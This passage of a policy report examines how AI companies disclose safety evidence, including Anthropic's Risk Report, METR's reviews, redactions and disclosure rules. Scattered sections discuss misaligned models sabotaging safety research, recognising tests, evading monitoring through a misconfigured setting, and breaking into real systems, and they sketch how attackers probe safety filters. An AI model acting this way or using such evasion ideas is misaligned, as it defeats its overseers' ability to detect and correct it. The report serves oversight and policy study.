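The best-known comparison across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored companies on 100 indicators covering training data, computing power, the model and its use after release. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle.

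The drop in the average score from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much less companies are publishing. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages are based on different sets of companies and indicators. The gap between 95 and 14 within one edition is more reliable evidence, because all the companies were scored on the same indicators.

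A second survey, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), scored xAI very differently. It used language models to score documentation automatically and gave most weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI scored about 80%, alongside Microsoft and Anthropic, while most providers scored below 60%. The two surveys' scores can both be right, because a company may publish a safety document with all the expected headings but disclose little about its data, its computing power and how people use its models. Automatically checking whether a topic appears also cannot establish whether the underlying test was any good.

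The *Atlas* survey is more persuasive about form. Its review of documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face found 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model. This inconsistency would make it harder for a regulator to find refusal rates and compare them across companies.

Neither survey's overall score measures how well a company's mitigations work. A company could gain many points in the Stanford index by describing its training data and energy use, but those descriptions don't show whether a filter stops an attack.

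### Late and missing cards

Some models have reached users with no card. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its card in August. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's reason has some merit, because a model weaker than one already on the market adds little new danger. But its refusals may still be worse than the stronger model's, and only a test would show that.

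A system card can also leave out some models in a family. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 plots results against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem, because the model's performance changes with that effort. A reader therefore cannot assume that a card for one version applies to another version that spends longer on each problem.

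California's deadline for transparency reports should now make late and missing cards rarer for the largest models, but it does little about thin ones.

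## Anthropic's Risk Report and METR's review of it

In a risk report, a company argues that its models together pose a certain level of risk, whereas a system card describes one model at its launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July and three kinds of danger: misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It might, for example, sabotage safety research while appearing to help with it.

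Because a risk report is about the company, it can cover models and problems that a system card would normally leave out. Anthropic included "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that it does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A system card could accurately list those filters without revealing that they were off for one group of users. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further disclosures, including a case in which unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

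### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change, though it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

Six of the argument's eight claims fit a scheme that *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adapted from METR. In this scheme, a model needs the means to cause harm unnoticed, a motive to do so, and an opportunity that access controls and monitoring have not removed.

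| Factor | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Means | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Motive | Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has missed is "very unlikely"; the expected harm from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations, is low |
| Opportunity | Mitigations are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known or situational misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden, pervasive misalignment |

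The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model.

Anthropic gives four arguments that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", but states a weaker conclusion for each. According to Anthropic, its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", while its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and its review of how it trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments can support a stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness. If the checks miss the same misaligned models, for instance because those models can tell when they are being tested, each check adds little to the others.

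Anthropic lists this weakness among the limitations of its argument, acknowledging that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The other limitations it lists are that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks and that capabilities can change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This may catch gaps in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence that Claude is aligned, since a misaligned model could write a reassuring review.

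### METR's review

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no other access to the company's evidence. They call the review "relatively lightweight".

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's mitigations and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher level of risk.

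It may seem unimportant why the risk is low, as long as it is low. An invented example shows why the reason matters. Suppose a company and its reviewer both estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities, and both call anything under 1% low:

| | Model has the means | It has a motive, given the means | Mitigations fail, given both | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, company's estimate | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0.02% |
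| Current model, reviewer's estimate | 2% | 20% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Next model, company's estimate | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Next model, reviewer's estimate | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |

They agree that the current model's risk is low, and they disagree about the next model's risk only because of a difference that had no practical consequence before. The calculation also assumes that the mitigations work equally well on both models, but a more capable model would probably get past them more often.

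Delaney and colleagues warn that arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to weaken as models improve. In this case, such arguments could be relied on only for a short time, because when METR's review appeared, the July models were three months old and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5.

It is also hard to establish the limits of a model's capabilities, because a developer can run out of tests hard enough to show that a capability is missing. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests measured software and research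 skills rather than covert action, so the results do not contradict the October review.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In an earlier review of a sabotage risk report on the same model, METR (2026) likewise agreed partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident.

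This kind of evidence is legitimate, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model. A regulator that receives a report on release day can rely only on the company's tests and argument, and METR found the argument in the February report inadequate.

### What the withheld evidence changed

The material redacted from the public version of the August report includes examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have rated the monitoring too highly.

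Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what monitoring misses are an information hazard. But METR could say which way the examples had moved its judgement without describing them, which is much of what a non-specialist reader needs. If METR had said only that it had seen the redacted passages, the public would have got the wrong impression.

Two weeks later, a larger redaction left readers with less evidence to judge for themselves. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could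 and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Nobody outside the two organisations could offer a second opinion on this evidence, although second opinions are most valuable when evidence is ambiguous.

METR used the same access to review another part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

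METR now states at the start of such documents whether redactions affected its conclusions. It did so in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Such a statement reveals almost none of a company's confidential information, and it helps readers decide how far to rely on the public version.

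Outside review can also improve a company's own records, because the company may find errors while preparing evidence for the reviewer. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

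### Who chooses the reviewer, and on what terms

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's feedback, and kept its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if a company can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the full set.

Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October, five days before the review appeared. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The November redactions show that a reviewer who is free to publish its conclusions can still be prevented from publishing the evidence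 for them.

Anthropic still decides which outside reviewers get access. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of the company's directors, can request an external review but had not done so by the August report. If the trustees chose the reviewer, its access would depend less directly on the managers whose work it was judging.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.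 Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can oversee a company with thousands of employees, and points out that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and banks cannot dismiss them.

The funding link is indirect, and Gyges concedes that nobody can prove the money was meant for METR. Other links are more direct. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote, with three others, the main report in Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR also reviewed that document.

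METR published a harsh judgement of Anthropic's report while Anthropic held a veto, which is some evidence against the charge of capture. But it has also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk level every time, from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to the two reviews of the August report. The risk may really have been low each time, or METR may be willing to criticise the evidence but reluctant to reject a conclusion. Outsiders will be able to distinguish these explanations only when METR reviews a model it considers dangerous, or when a reviewer without these ties examines the same evidence.

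### Whether companies act on the findings

A reviewer's finding makes a model safer only if the company acts on it. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), and counted 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

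Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings in ways that did not count. A response counted only if it was a concrete mitigation, such as a change to the model or a new limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem without saying so would score the same as one that did nothing. OpenAI's fix after SecureBio reported the 2.1% refusal rate, for example, would count only if OpenAI had documented it publicly and credited SecureBio.

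For the public, though, an undocumented fix is little better than none, because outsiders cannot tell whether the risk remains. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases led to binding action. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, they recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for others to verify the fixes. Under such procedures, Anthropic would document what it changed in its monitoring after METR's review and whether a repeated test found an improvement.

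### Reports on models used inside a company

In its report, Anthropic attributes much of the misalignment risk to its own use of its models and considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely by comparison. Models used inside a developer can have access to training systems, safety tests and model weights, often before anyone outside the company has examined the models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

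In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting these risks. One report could be used under the EU Code and the laws of California and New York, which let developers decide most of what an internal-use summary contains. A developer would report on any internal system that is riskier than everything it has released, whether because the system is more capable, has fewer mitigations, or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Model 2 would probably qualify on capability alone.

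The developer would have to update its argument within 14 days if new evidence undermined it, and would otherwise report every three months. Anthropic's August report came out 30 days after the date it describes. Under this standard, an update on a serious change in mid-July would have been due about two weeks before the report appeared.

Regulators would receive as complete a report as reasonably possible, and the public would receive a redacted summary. Details of how the developer guards against its own staff would go into a separate confidential annex, because a malicious employee could exploit them. The report would have to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. If the developer left out a recommended kind of evidence, it would have to explain why, since readers could not otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. For example, METR explained in its assessment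 of GPT-5 that the model's limited abilities made some sabotage tests unnecessary.

The standard also covers evidence about whether mitigations work. Delaney and colleagues consider arguments based on monitoring and access controls strongest when testers regularly try to defeat those measures. They also want developers to report even minor incidents of misbehaviour. They do not expect every report to cover everything on their long list.

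The proposal is weaker on what "acceptably safe" means. A developer would only have to argue that its internal use adds little risk compared with publicly available AI systems. If a competitor then released a dangerous model, the same internal system would look safer by comparison, even though its monitoring had not improved.

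## How much of the record should be public

No law or proposal described so far clearly entitles the public to learn how effective a provider's mitigations are. Outsiders get more information about test results, although it ranges from a full set of scores to a single sentence.

| Case | Results | Methods | Mitigations | Mitigation effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | AI Office, on request | AI Office, on request | AI Office, on request and in part | No express duty |
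| EU Code of Practice | AI Office in full; public in outline, if necessary | AI Office | AI Office in full; public in outline, if necessary | AI Office, through a comparison of risks and relevant test results |
| California and New York | Public summary | Public, in as much detail as the developer chooses | Public, in as much detail as the developer chooses | No express duty |
| Bowen and colleagues' proposal | Government in full; public learns which thresholds the model crossed | Not a separate item | Not a separate item | Government in full; public through a government summary |
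| STREAM | Public | Public, except sensitive details shown to an independent body | Public | Public, if the provider measured them |
| System cards of autumn 2026 | Public, often only as comparisons with earlier models | Public in part | Public | Rarely public |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Public with redactions; METR saw the internal version | Public with redactions; METR saw the internal version | Public with redactions; METR saw the internal version | Public mainly as judgements such as "likely"; METR saw further examples |

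The AI Office receives the most under the Code. The public would receive the most under STREAM, which no provider has to follow.

### Three positions on disclosure

McCaslin and colleagues come closest to wanting methods and results published by default, since STREAM lets a provider withhold only sensitive details. The main reason is that the provider runs the tests, writes them up and profits from the release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, draws a parallel with tobacco companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that these companies hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

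Publication also opens the evidence to people whom neither the company nor the regulator has chosen. Because Google DeepMind had published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, Reed and colleagues could compare them with those of human experts, a comparison the company had left out.

Some companies also want a publication duty, at least for summaries. In its letter supporting SB 53, reprinted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic argued that without the law, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". A company that already publishes a lot loses little from such a duty, while its rivals have to publish more.

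Bowen et al. and Delaney et al. would instead give the government detailed evidence and the public a smaller part of it. A regulator can use information that would be dangerous to publish, and it can ask again when an answer is poor. If the rules also set a minimum for public disclosure, companies cannot leave out whichever facts they like. Singer et al. expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety tests before allowing its release.

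In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the Californian law has no systematic way to verify compliance and sets no minimum for what companies must do. ARI argues that a company could lawfully publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

Experts outside industry tend to support independent checks. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 specialists for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Depending on the kind of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it. Only 7.9% of the sample worked in industry, and the survey's premise was that the law would require the audits and that competent regulators would oversee them.

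Government reviewers do not always get access to a model. Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, and in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing there, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). A government can also keep its review rules secret. The White House has a framework for reviewing frontier models, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it while open-source developers had largely been left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. In mid-October the administration had not released it, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). If the rules and the evidence are both secret, outsiders cannot tell whether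 a decision followed the rules.

Many companies would disclose less than either group of researchers wants. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a response to the second draft of the EU Code, a group of model providers argued that test results are likely to contain trade secrets, so a provider could instead write "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model". They wanted public reporting of tests by outside evaluators to "remain at the discretion of the provider". The paper is marked "confidential" but is available in the German parliament's public lobby register.

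The companies' best argument is that AI testing is immature. A rule that fixes what they must report could keep a poor method in use after researchers have found a better one, and the companies warned that the draft risked restricting emerging best practices. They also argued that they might be less willing to cooperate with outside assessors who could publish their results. This is plausible wherever access is voluntary, because a company that expects an embarrassing report can prevent the assessment by refusing to let the assessors in.

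But the request for a "general statement" went beyond keeping results from the public, because it concerned technical documentation meant for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. The companies that made the request asked for the Code to follow the Act's text more closely, yet Article 53 of the Act expressly requires the documentation to include evaluation results.

### Information that helps attackers

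The best reason for secrecy is that some information could enable harm if published, and even supporters of publication accept this reason for withholding some details. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with deep access could learn how to bypass mitigations and where safety classifiers are weak, and that this information would help an attacker if it leaked.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that companies can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who can fix them. Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, quoted this passage in their joint letter on SB 53. They warned that without "ironclad safeguards" the law's requirements "could unintentionally make us less safe", because criminals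 or foreign governments might steal the summaries that companies send to the state.

A government office that holds many companies' risk assessments is an attractive target for theft, which is a reason to protect its files and to leave working attack methods out of them. The risk of theft does not justify keeping general findings from the public, and the quoted passage explicitly allows publishing them.

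Deciding how much to publish about mitigations is harder. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and keep only the key secret. A filter on users' requests cannot be secured this way, because it is a statistical classifier that makes mistakes, and anyone with a copy can search for those mistakes in private.

A provider has a good reason to withhold a filter's design and training examples, but a much weaker one to withhold its failure rate. If a filter misses 2% of disguised requests, an attacker with a copy of it could try 10,000 requests on their own computer, find about 200 that get through, and send only those. An attacker who knows only the failure rate would need about 50 attempts on average to get one request through, which would give the provider about 49 blocked requests from which to notice the attack and close the account.

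Attackers can still make some use of the failure rate to decide which provider to try first. However, they can often find this out cheaply, and some of this information is already public, such as FAR.AI's $58 estimate for Grok 4.5. Customers can use the same figures to choose a better-protected model.

If publishing a failure rate would be dangerous, the provider may only need to delay publication. SecureBio found a 2.1% refusal rate in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI fixed the fault before outsiders read about it.

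An evaluator can also describe a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found a flaw in how Anthropic identified its internal AI agents' activity. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify that activity, making it much less likely to be monitored. The paper does not name the setting, but readers still learn that the monitoring had a serious gap.

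### Leaked test questions and trade secrets

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model would get 100 of 200 questions right. If the provider publishes 40 typical questions and the model memorises their answers, it will get all 40 right instead of about 20, and its score will rise from 50% to 60% although its ability has not changed. A later test of dangerous capabilities would make the model look more dangerous than it is. If the test measured refusals, memorised questions could make the model's mitigations look more effective than they are.

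This is a good reason to keep questions and answer keys private, but not the score, the number of questions, the format or the refusal rate. STREAM asks for only one sample question, and a provider can use one it has retired from the test. An independent body can hold the full set and check that the sample is typical.

Trade secrets cover more of the record, and companies object to disclosing them even to some regulators. When Google signed the Code, it warned that "requirements that expose trade secrets" could slow the development of AI in Europe. The concern is well founded for some details. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can infer a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes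 a waiting period before such evaluators can join a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior American bank examiners.

A training method is valuable because competitors do not have it. Test scores are less sensitive, and companies already advertise their models' coding and mathematics scores on the day of release. A competitor could not learn how to build a model from the number of cyberattack tasks it completes. Elicitation methods are more sensitive than scores but less sensitive than training methods. A company may have spent months developing software that helps its model complete long tasks, so it can reasonably describe that software only in general terms, while giving the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools available.

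In their letter on SB 53, the three industry groups also objected to having to justify redactions, and preferred to exempt trade secrets and other confidential information from disclosure altogether. An exemption would protect secrets better, because even a blacked-out passage shows a competitor where to look. But if a company can leave out a passage without marking the omission, readers cannot tell whether it contained a secret or a bad result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says that redactions should not conceal findings merely because they are unfavourable to the developer. A reviewer who has seen the full text can check this, as METR did when it stated whether redactions had affected its conclusions.

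### Cost, legal exposure and length

An unsigned industry paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the second draft's public transparency requirements excessive and said that writing and releasing reports every six months "keeps essential personnel away from core business". Twelve European digital associations later said the third draft's reporting obligations were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

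If a provider has already run a test, publishing the score, the version tested and the number of attempts takes little extra work. But measuring a mitigation's effect for the first time can be expensive. In the earlier invented example, five skilled testers each spent 40 hours attacking the released model, which would cost $30,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. That would be a minor expense for OpenAI or Google but a serious one for a small company.

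Investigations can cost far more. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI examining the break-in at Hugging Face, but needed six. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages cost roughly $400,000 in model use. That is a good reason not to require such an investigation for every release. But keeping the findings secret would have saved almost none of the cost, because it came from finding the facts.

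The objection about delay is stronger when a report needs careful redaction. A public report could give the main results at release and the details later, within a grace period like the one the EU Code allows for the Model Report.

Legal exposure may do more to discourage clear writing. The three industry groups complained that SB 53 imposes "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", although that sum is the maximum and the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a penalty. Without such a period, a company's lawyers have an incentive to replace "we will test each release for 40 hours" with "we will test as appropriate".

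Companies were already writing like this before the fines existed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

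Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments, so the scores do not measure how carefully the companies work in practice. Fear of Californian fines is probably not the main cause of the vague wording, since the law took effect only in January 2026. The vagueness is also avoidable, because a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The fear of fines applies more to promises than to measurements. A company that promises to keep attackers' success rate below 5% may break that promise through bad luck, but one that reports 5 successes in 100 attempts violates a ban on false statements only if the figure is wrong or misleading.

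An accurate test result can still hurt a company in a lawsuit, even if the company shares it only with a regulator or reviewer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company might therefore avoid tests whose results could later be used against it. *Embedded Assessments* also points out that when assessments are voluntary, the companies that agree to them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid. This is an argument for imposing the same duty on every large provider.

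Long reports can also make results hard to find. A customer looking for a refusal rate may have to search a card of almost 200 pages, and a company can publish a bad result where few readers will notice it. Shorter reports would help those readers, but independent evaluators need the details. A provider can serve both without omitting results by putting the main figures in a standard table at the front and the methods after it.

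### Evidence from clinical trials

Medicine has decades of experience with reporting standards and compulsory publication, and a well-documented case in which a regulator saw much more than the public. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 trials with what had appeared in medical journals.

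| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA judged 51% to be positive. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

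The antidepressant trials are strong evidence against relying on company summaries, even when a capable regulator has the full record. The FDA could use all the evidence in its decisions, but doctors and patients relied on a selection that made the drugs look better. Researchers discovered the difference only because they could obtain the FDA's reviews. The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules would make it much harder to compare AI providers' files with their published claims in the same way.

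Reporting checklists have helped modestly. CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reports of randomised trials and has a similar purpose to STREAM. A Cochrane review by Lucy Turner, Larissa Shamseer and colleagues (2012) covered evaluations of more than 16,000 trial reports. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Many journals endorsed the checklist without enforcing it, and better journals may have been more likely to endorse it. A voluntary standard for AI reports may therefore bring only modest gains unless someone checks the reports against it.

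Legal duties to publish have also had mixed success. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results in a public registry within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of these trials, including 41% on time. The government could impose large daily fines but had not yet imposed any.

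In the European Union, where similar rules applied, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found results for about half of 7,274 trials. Companies reported 68% of theirs, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors reported only 11%. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since most of the largest providers are companies with legal departments, but it also suggests that small developers and research groups may need a simple form and some help.

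The comparison with drug trials has important limits. Publishing how a filter works can help an attacker defeat it, while publishing how a drug trial worked does not make the drug less effective. A provider may also change its mitigations within weeks, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Most importantly, many drug trials include a comparison group from the start, so a duty to publish the results reveals the drug's effect. Many AI providers never test the same model with and without its mitigations, so requiring them to publish their results would not reveal the mitigations' effect.

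The evidence from medicine is most relevant to selective reporting, because AI providers can also choose which tests outsiders see. It supports a fixed public minimum, enforced by a regulator, that covers every relevant test, including those with bad results. It gives much less support for publishing every technical detail, since selective reporting of the antidepressant trials would have been largely solved if outsiders had known that all 74 existed and how each had turned out.

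### Disclosing the choices behind a safety claim

Even a complete set of results depends on decisions that look technical but involve judgement. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes that providers disclose these decisions. One of her examples, from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, is that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what the model could do, assuming that a model that refuses a task may be able to complete it.

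In the example of 100 cyberattack tasks, suppose the tested version completes 60, refuses 15 and fails 25. Its score is 60 if refusals count as failures and 75 if they count as successes. If the released version completes 5, the measured mitigation effect is either 55 or 70 tasks, from the same transcripts. Counting refusals as successes, as OpenAI does, is the cautious way to estimate the model's abilities, but it could also make the mitigations look more effective than they are. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible but objects that nothing in the card distinguishes it from a purely technical step.

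Her second example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main protection and wrote that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Better tests could measure how much monitoring had weakened, but people would still have to decide how much weakening is acceptable. The third example concerns Anthropic, which withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release and, days later, committed to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions affected how much outsiders could check, and Anthropic did not have to explain either one.

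Under the proposal, the AI Office would keep a public list of the points at which such choices arise, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Providers would state what they had decided at each point and the principle behind it. The AI Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare them and ask outliers to explain theirs. Martino Lena suggests including the list in the next revision of the Code.

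Most of the arguments for secrecy have little force here. Neither attackers nor competitors gain anything from knowing how OpenAI counts refusals. Publishing this also takes little effort, because the company has already made the decision. Legal exposure is the exception. A sentence like "We released the model although our monitoring had become less reliable" could be used against the company in court, so companies would be tempted to write something blander.

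The proposal does little to prevent this, because it deliberately leaves open what counts as a good justification. A provider could answer every point with a remark about balancing safety and usefulness, and the AI Office, with its small staff, would have to press for better answers. Still, if a competitor had given a specific answer, a bland one would be easier to challenge than no answer at all.

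The date of each choice matters as well. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit from the treatment. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials and state their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes may have contributed, but researchers who had named their main outcome in advance could no longer search the results for one that looked good. Similarly, a provider is more believable if it decided how to count refusals before it saw the scores.

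## How a documentation duty can be worded

Drafters have used five techniques to specify how much a provider must document, and most texts combine several of them.

| Technique | Example | What a regulator could check | How a provider could comply without informing anyone | How quickly the wording dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | "Detailed description" (Annex XI) | Whether a description exists and is not plainly too thin | Write ten pages on the method and one line on the result | Slowly |
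| Required fields | Template for training-content summaries | Whether each field has a relevant answer | Fill a field with a general statement | Within years, as new tests and mitigations appear |
| Minimum quantity | Five random samples (EU Code) | Whether the provider reached the number | Do the minimum on an easy test | Quickly for testing effort, slowly for deadlines |
| Graded criteria | STREAM | Which criteria a report meets, and how fully | Admit that a measurement is missing | Within years, unless someone issues new versions |
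| Best practice | "State-of-the-art" elicitation (EU Code) | Whether the method matches the best ones the regulator knows of | Follow a weak habit that other companies share | Hardly at all, though its meaning keeps changing |

Drafters can easily agree on an undefined adjective such as "detailed", but a duty that relies on one is hard to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's edition of Annex XI uses "detailed description" four times without defining "detailed". Two of the four requirements begin with "where applicable", so the provider also first decides whether they apply.

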